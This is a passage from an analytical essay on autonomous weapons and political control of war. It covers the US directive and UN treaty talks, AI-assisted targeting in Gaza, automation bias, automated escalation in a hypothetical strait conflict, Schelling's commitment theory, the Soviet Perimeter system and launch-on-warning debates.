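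According to the Congressional Research Service, judgement in this sense means human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" a force uses the weapon. It doesn't require manual control. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request operator input. Maren's officer could meet these conditions by approving a description of supply boats, a stretch of water and a six-hour period. He wouldn't have to see a boat before the drone sank it.

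In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate judgement for the whole process of an attack and focus less on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would rather have Congress decide, and its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. A president can order a new directive within months, as the June memorandum shows, but only Congress can change a statute.

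The main international forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has spent years drafting possible rules under the convention. A draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, a milder statement had replaced the prohibition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with the law.

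That draft also listed how states should provide it. A human has to assess the legal obligations. Commanders have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate the effects. The system must not significantly change its own mission, and it needs an off switch or a way to disable itself. These limits matter because the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

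The draft did not specify when people should exercise their judgement. The group's chair had asked whether they could do so indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, the officer's approval of a boat's description at 10 p.m. covers the boat the drone finds at 2 a.m.

The experts adopted a final report in September 2026, after more cuts to its text. The chair dropped a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others also weakened the text, which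 lost its references to ethics, predictability and explainability.

By then, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. The chair also clarified what counts as an autonomous weapon. If Maren's officer watches three particular boats load ammunition and sends a drone after them, he has chosen the targets himself, so the drone apparently falls outside the definition. If he sends it after "supply boats", the drone chooses which boats of that class to attack, and the definition applies.

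The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants some limits that don't depend on anyone's judgement during an attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of unlawful attack.

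It would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are military only because of how an armed force uses them, and that use can change. An army might borrow a civilian bus to move soldiers and then return it, and a weapon still targeting the bus would hit civilians.

| Rule | Could Maren's drone attack boats that supply Sker? |
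| --- | --- |
| US directive, 2023 | Yes, if its design passes review and the officer sets suitable limits |
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Yes, within limits on area, time, targets and number of attacks |
| Red Cross proposal | No, if they are civilian boats put to military use |

The Red Cross proposal would have saved the sailors from Ostrand, since a fishing boat that carries ammunition is a military target only because of how it is used. That reason has nothing to do with Ostrand's ports. The proposal would also have forced Maren to enforce the blockade with crews or remote operators, or to give it up.

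### What the conference decided in November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Before the meeting, campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

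Much of the dispute was about single words. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". In the earlier expert talks, most states wanted to remove "lethal" from the weapons' description, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

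The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia's delegate argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomy could reduce the harm of war. Austria replied that separate national interpretations would undermine the law. Both are partly right, because the law does apply to autonomous weapons, but a rule that each government interprets for itself does not protect an officer in Maren from a lax interpretation by Tolvia.

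Support for a treaty has grown a great deal. Forty countries had called for new law by the previous review conference, when Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. The same committee's resolution had received 156 votes a year earlier. But the Assembly can't bind its members, and the convention works by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them can block an agreement.

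Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that great powers consistently oppose new rules while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence, and that both make the usual exchange of concessions less likely. Supporters of new rules could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

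### What the law of war leaves out

Even the strictest of these proposals regulates only attacks, not the political aims of the war. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war and whatever they want from it. The law on when states may use force is separate and comes mostly from the UN Charter. If the two were combined, each side would claim that its cause was just and allow itself looser rules.

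An attacker has to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and respect proportionality. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Political advantage isn't part of the comparison. The death of a civilian sailor from Ostrand counts as much as the death of one from Tolvia, which is right for a law that protects people. But Maren's cabinet needs Ostrand's ports, so the two deaths would have different consequences for it. An officer can therefore apply the law correctly and still approve an attack that turns Ostrand against Maren.

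### Twelve thousand targets in 27 days

Most of the publicly available figures on how quickly software can supply targets come from Israel's war in Gaza. Accounts of the war often confuse two programs, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

In early November 2023, 27 days into the war, the Israeli military published the best-known number, crediting its targets directorate with more than 12,000 targets. A month later, a *Guardian* article on the Gospel reported that the directorate had identified these targets. The directorate used the Gospel alongside other sources, so the total doesn't show how many targets came from the software. Bombing went on at a similar pace, with 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham,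 who cited the military in *+972 Magazine*.

Twelve thousand targets in 27 days is about 444 a day. If *n* is the number of targets a day and *t* is the time a reviewer spends on each, the work takes *n* × *t*:

| Time on each target | Review time for a day's targets | Eight-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 222 hours | about 28 |
| 5 minutes | 37 hours | about 5 |
| 20 seconds | 2.5 hours | about a third of one |

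Twenty-eight officers is a small number for an army, so needing that many doesn't show that careful review was impossible. It would be harder to recruit 28 people who knew the neighbourhood, the law and the state of the negotiations. At higher rates, even finding enough reviewers would be difficult. Spending half an hour on each target at a rate of 1,000 targets an hour would require 500 reviewers working at once.

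Generating a target is also different from approving a strike. Typically, software or an analyst nominates a building, and intelligence staff check it and add it to a list. Lawyers and a commander then review it. Perhaps months later, another team chooses a weapon and a time and should check who is inside. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that its software had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, half of which the military had attacked, compared with about 50 targets a year in the past. The check just before the strike matters most for political control, because a peace offer may have arrived since the nomination.

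The 20 seconds in the table come from Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender, so the last row combines two programs and only illustrates the scale. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who told him that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said a sample check had found the program wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

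The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who have to examine each target independently. Abraham's account relies on anonymous officers, and the military hasn't released records that would confirm or refute it. If his account is accurate, the reviews hardly amount to judgement. Davidovic wants human judgement to help explain why a target was chosen, and checking that a name belongs to a man explains almost nothing about that choice.

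### Why people accept the machine's answer

More time would help only if officers used it to look for mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, and to miss problems it doesn't flag. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. Both groups could see the gauges, but when the computer failed to give an alert, its users responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time. Students without a computer responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time.

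Knowing AI well seems to help people avoid relying on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. That is a reason to train reviewers properly, though officers in a war may behave differently from members of the public at a screen.

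Greater accuracy can weaken human review. Suppose an officer reviews 16 nominated targets a day. If one nomination in ten is wrong, she will see at least one mistake on about four days out of five. If one in a hundred is wrong, she will see a mistake about once a week, and on the other days she will see only correct nominations and learn to trust the machine. The more accurate software will probably still cause fewer wrongful attacks overall, but her approval will add less protection.

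The Israeli military described the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. The two could match more often because the software improved or because people stopped disagreeing with it. In their draft of December 2025, the experts ask states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but include no way to tell whether states have succeeded. Armies could copy airport security, which tests staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. In Maren, mistakes would occasionally be planted on the list, and the commander would know how many the officers caught.

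### When the radio link fails

Human approval requires a communication link, which an enemy will try to jam. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. An armed drone that loses contact could return home, wait, attack a boat that an officer has already approved, or choose another boat to attack.

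The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators, but it didn't apply this restriction to fully autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged both sides to use drones that fly the last part of an attack by themselves after an operator has picked the target. The political situation rarely changes in the seconds or minutes between the operator's approval and the strike.

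Maren's drone has approval for six hours. Suppose the officer launches it at ten in the evening, Tolvia jams the link at eleven, and Ostrand offers to guarantee passage at midnight. If the drone returns when it loses contact, Tolvia can lift the blockade at any time by jamming the link. If the drone continues, it may keep sinking boats until four in the morning, even though the cabinet no longer wants it to. A shutoff timer would probably satisfy the experts' draft, which accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to a remote off switch. The cabinet would still have to decide how many hours of unwanted attacks it could tolerate, and a shorter period would mean more launches.

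### Frightened soldiers and patient machines

Some soldiers and lawyers doubt that a person's approval makes attacks more careful. A frightened soldier may shoot early because waiting could get him killed. A drone can wait, move closer or let the enemy shoot it down, and it does not act out of revenge. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law when their operators know it, and he considers a ban counterproductive.

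The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that the critics compare machines with an idealized soldier, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers often fail to do so. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the American military, found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents he examined in Afghanistan.

Much of the advantage of autonomous weapons comes from taking people out of danger, which doesn't require autonomy. A remote operator can also sacrifice a drone to get a better look. Autonomy helps when the link to the operator is down, when an attack leaves no time for a person to react, or when software recognises objects better than people do. There is little public evidence on the last point, because armed forces haven't published error rates for people and autonomous weapons in the same conditions.

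A machine's calm also carries risks. *Crimes of Dispassion* recalls that systematic violence featured in colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and warns that autonomous weapons could make killing more systematic. A machine that never panics also won't refuse an order unless its makers design it to. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies to Heller that critics can object to a machine replacing a person in a role that has relied on human judgement, without believing that the machine decides as a person does.

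Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his own mistake. He led an American Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them nearly blinded by a ricochet. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

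Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and in his view soldiers read intention and context while a machine compares patterns. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change this.

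His story counts against trusting human judgement, because all his sources agreed and he was still wrong. It supports having a machine check people at least as strongly as it supports having people check a machine. One firefight also cannot prove the claim that software will never be able to understand what is happening on a street. He is more convincing about where the risk is greatest today, since the child by the road is much harder to classify than an incoming missile.

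Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. His distinction is based on how hard it is to tell objects apart. The water off Sker may be nearly empty and easy for a sensor to read at two in the morning, but a single boat there can still bring a third country into the war.

### What an approver would have to know

In May 1999, during its air war against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. Its method of locating the office was faulty, and several layers of human review missed the mistake. The databases that should have revealed it still listed the embassy at an old address, though diplomats in Belgrade knew the current one. An intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The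 bombs hit the building that the planners had chosen, killed three Chinese journalists and set off a crisis with Beijing.

Legal review would have required the correct address too. To judge the political consequences as well, an approver needs knowledge that people usually keep far from a targeting desk:

| What Maren's approver needs to know | Who is likely to know it |
| --- | --- |
| Which country will mourn the crew? | Port agents and the foreign ministry |
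| Has anyone made an offer since the target went on the list? | Negotiators and a few ministers |
| Will Tolvia's leaders see the attack as routine or as a new stage of the war? | Ambassadors and intelligence analysts |
| Does sinking the boat still help to get the treaty? | The cabinet |

Some of this is secret for good reasons. If Maren's foreign minister is talking to Tolvia through a private channel, she won't want a hundred targeting officers to find out. She can protect the talks by sending down an unexplained restriction, such as an order to leave boats north of a certain line alone until morning. This works only if someone who knows about the talks sees tonight's targets, or at least the kinds of target the software is about to propose.

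Political leaders can review only a few attacks themselves. In the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. He may have done so without real scrutiny, which can happen even when no machine is involved, or commanders may have proposed only the strikes that he was likely to accept. A threshold based on civilian deaths would not have covered the boat off Sker, where the only people killed were eleven sailors.

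Software could apply a broader filter. If 4 of the day's 444 targets carry a serious political risk, a filter that catches three of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 440 would send about 25 targets a day to senior reviewers. At half an hour each, that is 12.5 hours of work, which two well-informed people could do. The filter would also miss one politically risky target a day, or 27 in 27 days. A stricter version might catch all four but wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. It would send about 92 targets a day to review, which would require six reviewers who know what the foreign ministry knows. Maren could also approve fewer attacks.

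## Escalation, automatic retaliation and ending a war

Maren's cabinet has to convince Tolvia's leaders that signing its treaty is better than fighting on, which doesn't require destroying Tolvia. Its attacks are therefore also a way of negotiating. The blockade causes a loss that Tolvia can end by signing. Maren leaves the Tolvian mainland alone, which shows that its aims are limited and keeps a worse threat in reserve. This works only if Tolvia's leaders understand what Maren means and Maren can stop when they agree.

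### Force as a message

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, set out this view of war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought enemies could settle on limits without talking, as long as the limits were conspicuous. A river that neither side's bombers cross is easier to recognise than a 20 per cent cut in air raids. A threat also has to convince the enemy that resistance will bring the punishment and that compliance will prevent it.

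People often misread such signals. The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam for 37 days from Christmas 1965 to encourage talks, and Hanoi called the pause a trick. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow about the procedure, but the crew of one submarine, B-59, apparently hadn't heard of it and thought they were under attack. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the submarine's nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it.

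Automated forces make it harder to tell which events are signals. If Maren's software halves its strikes because fog hides the targets, Tolvia may see a concession, and if the cabinet then orders a real pause, Tolvia may think fog caused that too. James Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that leaders already find it hard to show resolve and restraint at once, and that machine speed will make it much harder by leaving no time for subtle signals. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, as Schelling's was, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation.

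### An exchange that nobody ordered

Suppose both navies are patrolling the strait with unmanned boats the night before peace talks open. Both governments have authorised the boats and coastal batteries to defend themselves without waiting for permission, since the enemy could sink a boat in the meantime.

1. To strengthen its hand in the talks, Maren's cabinet moves its patrol line two kilometres closer to the Tolvian coast.
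2. Tolvia's coastal defence software classifies the movement as a possible attack. It switches several radars from searching to tracking, so that its missiles are ready.
3. Maren's boats detect the tracking radars. In the data used to train their software, this pattern usually came just before a missile launch, so one boat fires at a radar.
4. Tolvia's software registers the hit and fires at the three nearest boats before it can lose more radars.
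5. Maren's software loses contact with three boats at once, which meets its condition for a major attack. It sends drones against the launchers along the coast, including some beside the port where Ostrand's ships load.

All this might take two minutes. The duty officers on each side think the enemy attacked without provocation, and the ministers hear about the battle when it is over. Both programs worked as their makers intended, and an inspector who tested either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong. A human captain might also have fired at the radar, but he might have remembered the talks and wondered why Tolvia would start a battle the night before them.

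Speed matters because it determines how many rounds take place before anyone can intervene. Suppose each side answers an attack with one and a half times as much force. After twelve rounds, an exchange that began with one missile has grown to about 130 missiles a round. Ministers have half a day to call a halt if each round takes an hour, but only two minutes if it takes ten seconds. If each side instead answers with four fifths of the force it received, the exchange shrinks to about 7 per cent of its original size after twelve rounds. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by making their weapons respond more slowly or with less force. However, an enemy who knows the response will be weak may be more willing to strike first.

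Financial markets have had a similar problem. In May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. The exchange could do this because it ran the market, but no one has that kind of control over both sides in a war. Maren and Tolvia would have to agree on an automatic pause beforehand, or each build one into its own weapons and hope that the other did too.

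Some evidence comes from games with human players. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, draws on a wargame about a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems. The players used their systems' different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

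This makes step 1 more worrying, because leaders may increase their weapons' autonomy as a signal just when an accident would be most dangerous. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation, and suggest that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones. They ran only a single game, though, which can show how such an accident might happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

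CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled experiment that found less cause for concern. In crisis simulations in early 2023, the organisers randomly varied what players faced, including how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they generally combined several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The two results are compatible because CSIS studied how people choose to respond to a rival with AI, whereas the escalation in RAND's game came from weapons that acted faster than people could.

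Putting a remote operator in charge of each boat would help less than one might expect. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a wargame set in the South China Sea in 2030, in which the United States and China both deployed large unmanned forces. The article notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working. An operator in Maren might see only the radar warning that made the boat fire.

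### When giving up control serves policy

Leaders sometimes want to lose control, or at least to appear to have lost it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling used the term "commitment" for this kind of move, which gives someone an advantage by removing his own choices.

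Commitment matters most for nuclear threats, because carrying one out against a nuclear-armed enemy would probably destroy the country that made it. The enemy may reasonably doubt that any leader would carry out such a threat on purpose. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still raise the risk of an accidental one, for example by putting forces on high alert, and let the enemy decide how long to accept that risk.

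Schelling illustrated this with a little black box that had some chance of starting a war each day and would keep running until the enemy gave in. If the daily chance were 1 in 200, the risk over 30 days would be about 14 per cent. Even a small risk can be enough to make the enemy give in. Suppose the enemy would lose *S* by giving in and *W* in a nuclear war. If the probability of war is *r* when it resists and *c* when it gives in, it should give in when (*r* − *c*) × *W* is greater than *S*. If a war would be a thousand times as bad as giving in, a difference in probability of just over one in a thousand is enough. The side that owns the box runs the same risk of war.

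The value of *c* matters because a machine that fires by accident whether or not the enemy complies gives the enemy no reason to comply. James Johnson lists other ways automatic retaliation could go wrong, such as corrupted data or a third country faking an attack. He recognises the argument that an enemy has less reason to test a response that no leader can call off, but concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely advantage in bargaining.

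#### The Soviet Perimeter system

In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system that resembled Schelling's box in some ways, called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand" in the West. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found that its link to the leadership was dead, authority to launch passed to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

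Sources disagree about whether Perimeter could launch without that officer. James Johnson describes it as an automated system for retaliatory launch, and mentions media reports that it now uses AI. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, said that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational, but outsiders can't check what it does today. The more reliable accounts describe pre-delegation, which means giving someone authority in advance to use force if stated conditions are met. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances.

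Perimeter fits Schelling's theory poorly because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a commitment can't influence an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich explained the system differently: Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch at the first warning. If he was right, Perimeter's purpose was to give leaders more time to judge the warning. It would have strengthened political control in the first minutes of a crisis but weakened it after the leaders were dead. This explanation is plausible, though it comes from someone who helped build the system.

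#### Launch on warning

The alternative Yarynich had in mind is launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that gets government records declassified, published documents from the American debate about it. Early radars could give about fifteen minutes' warning. A 1975 study estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. Eisenhower's planners had already noticed the main problem, which is that a government can recall a bomber but not a missile.

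Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough survived an attack. The Carter administration nonetheless put a version of launch on warning into the war plan. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems weren't good enough and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". That November, the North American air-defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack.

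In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and didn't pass the report on as a real attack. He later said he would have expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. His guess therefore depended partly on what an American government would want from a nuclear war, which the satellites couldn't measure.

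President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning stated that the United States wouldn't rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but that Soviet planners had to be left with "strong uncertainty" about its response. This comes close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. In *Loose cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020) wanted to drop launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack and order retaliation later. Like Yarynich's version of Perimeter, such a system would spare leaders from having to decide within minutes, but it wouldn't weaken their control afterwards.

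### Are automated threats more credible?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic on people in Britain. Everyone in their experiments first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read another version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO ignores the warning. In the version some participants read, he also announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a violation.

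The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Under the vague threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent under an explicit threat of either kind. Automation raised the average estimate of that probability by a further 12 percentage points, and raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 11 to 20 per cent.

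Participants in the first study read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second study, with about 1,060 people, because a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study is the most relevant to governments, because the participants were 117 members of the British parliament. Each of them read all three threats. These were their average estimates:

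| Threat | Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | Russia uses one by mistake if NATO doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 34.3% | Not reported |
| Explicit, not automated | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 28.2% |

The differences between the last two rows aren't statistically significant, so automation didn't make the threat noticeably more credible to the MPs. They were still about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

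Schelling's logic doesn't easily explain this. An MP should respond to the difference between *r* and *c*, which was about 12 percentage points for the ordinary threat and 11 for the automated one. The same problem appears in the first study, where automation raised fears of a mistaken launch by about 13 points, slightly more than it raised the threat's credibility. Complying might still make sense if Russia would then switch the system off, since the risk of an accident would end with the crisis.

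Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other explanations. The MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when no one could bargain with the computer, or they may have thought an automatic system would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

In both explicit versions, participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find it very hard to confirm that Putin had no secret way to turn the system off. The experiments suggest that leaders could be tempted to automate nuclear threats, but the advantage looks small and uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend that any country do this.

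### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning. He wanted the courts to stop the government from delegating the launch decision to computers, and a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him. Johnson argued that the Constitution lets only Congress declare war, so a peacetime launch based on a computer's warning would take that power away from Congress. He also argued that the Constitution requires the president to use his own discretion as commander-in-chief, so he can't hand the decision to a computer.

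The complaint included a Senate report on false alerts as evidence that the danger was real. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate signals from warning sensors, nearly seven a day. At the appeal hearing in July 1985, Johnson's lawyer said that Congress could remove the first objection by approving the policy but could do nothing about the second.

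The government's lawyer replied that the court didn't have to decide whether launch on warning was a good idea, because such questions belong to the president and Congress. When he said that a nuclear launch would be limited in time, a judge answered that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". The lawyer also argued that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it.

The trial court had dismissed the case as a political question. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, according to *The State* (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, so a ruling would have been an advisory opinion, which federal courts may not give. Johnson sued again and lost in the same appeals court in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Beezer.

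The courts never decided whether a president may let a computer start a war, and the reason they gave in 1985 shows how hard it would be to get a ruling. Reagan's policy was to keep Soviet planners unsure whether he would launch on warning, and that secrecy also made it very difficult for an American citizen to prove that he might.

### A purpose fixed in advance

The political purpose of a system like Perimeter is to prevent an attack, so it has already failed once there is an attack to retaliate against. Retaliation can't restore destroyed cities, and it may kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. The machine would be carrying out a conditional order that no longer serves a political purpose in any useful sense, because the order was only useful as a deterrent.

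The decision to build such a machine and turn it on can still be political and carefully considered. James Johnson argues that fully automatic launch would lack the proper authority that just war theory requires. A government could reply that it gave its authority when it turned the machine on. The strength of that reply depends on the launch conditions the government chose. A cabinet would probably be dead after the nuclear destruction of its capital, so it is hard to think of much it could learn then that would change its mind. But in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, the machine launches at the first sign of NATO aircraft or missiles. An aircraft might have strayed, or the two sides might have reached an agreement an hour earlier, and the government would still be alive and would want to know that before it started a nuclear war.

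A more intelligent machine would be worse at automatic nuclear retaliation. Off Sker, Maren would like an agent that notices when an attack no longer serves the purpose of the war. But an agent in charge of nuclear retaliation that could notice this might decide not to fire, and an enemy who expected that would find the threat less credible. Anyone who builds a machine for commitment therefore has to prevent it from reconsidering, even though a government needs it to reconsider in most other kinds of war.

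Britain leaves the final decision on nuclear retaliation to people. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who may open them only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or tell the commander to use his own judgement. As with automatic retaliation, the prime minister's purpose is fixed in advance, but the commander knows why it mattered and can refuse to carry out the order.

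Britain, France and the United States jointly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The US Congress included a similar statement of policy in its defence act for 2025. Schwartz and Horowitz list Britain, France, the United States and China, but not Russia, as having made such commitments.

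The short statement by Biden and Xi doesn't define human control, and neither country can check whether the other complies. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning and advice that come before it. A president with six minutes to accept a computer's recommendation would satisfy it, and so would Perimeter if the officer in the bunker makes the final choice. A promise about time would go further, such as a promise that a country's leaders will never have to decide before a warhead lands.

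### Making a war stop

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who publicly criticised launch on warning, observed in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the first battles in great detail and give far less thought to how the fighting will end. Once people have died, leaders find it hard to accept terms they could have had without a war. Ministers who want to make concessions risk being called traitors, while generals can usually suggest one more operation that might improve the terms. Often a government makes peace only after one group within it defeats another.

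*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, sets three objectives for leaders in a war between nuclear powers. The objectives are to discourage further escalation, encourage the enemy to de-escalate, and end the fighting in a way that promises a durable peace. The paper concludes that no single theory of how to win can achieve all three, so leaders have to adapt as the enemy's choices reveal more about its judgement and resolve.

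Ending a war also requires the armed forces to obey an order to stop fighting. When the Japanese emperor decided to surrender in August 1945, a group of officers occupied the palace grounds and tried to stop the broadcast of his announcement. Machines would have the advantage of having no honour to defend, but the greater danger is that the order wouldn't reach them.

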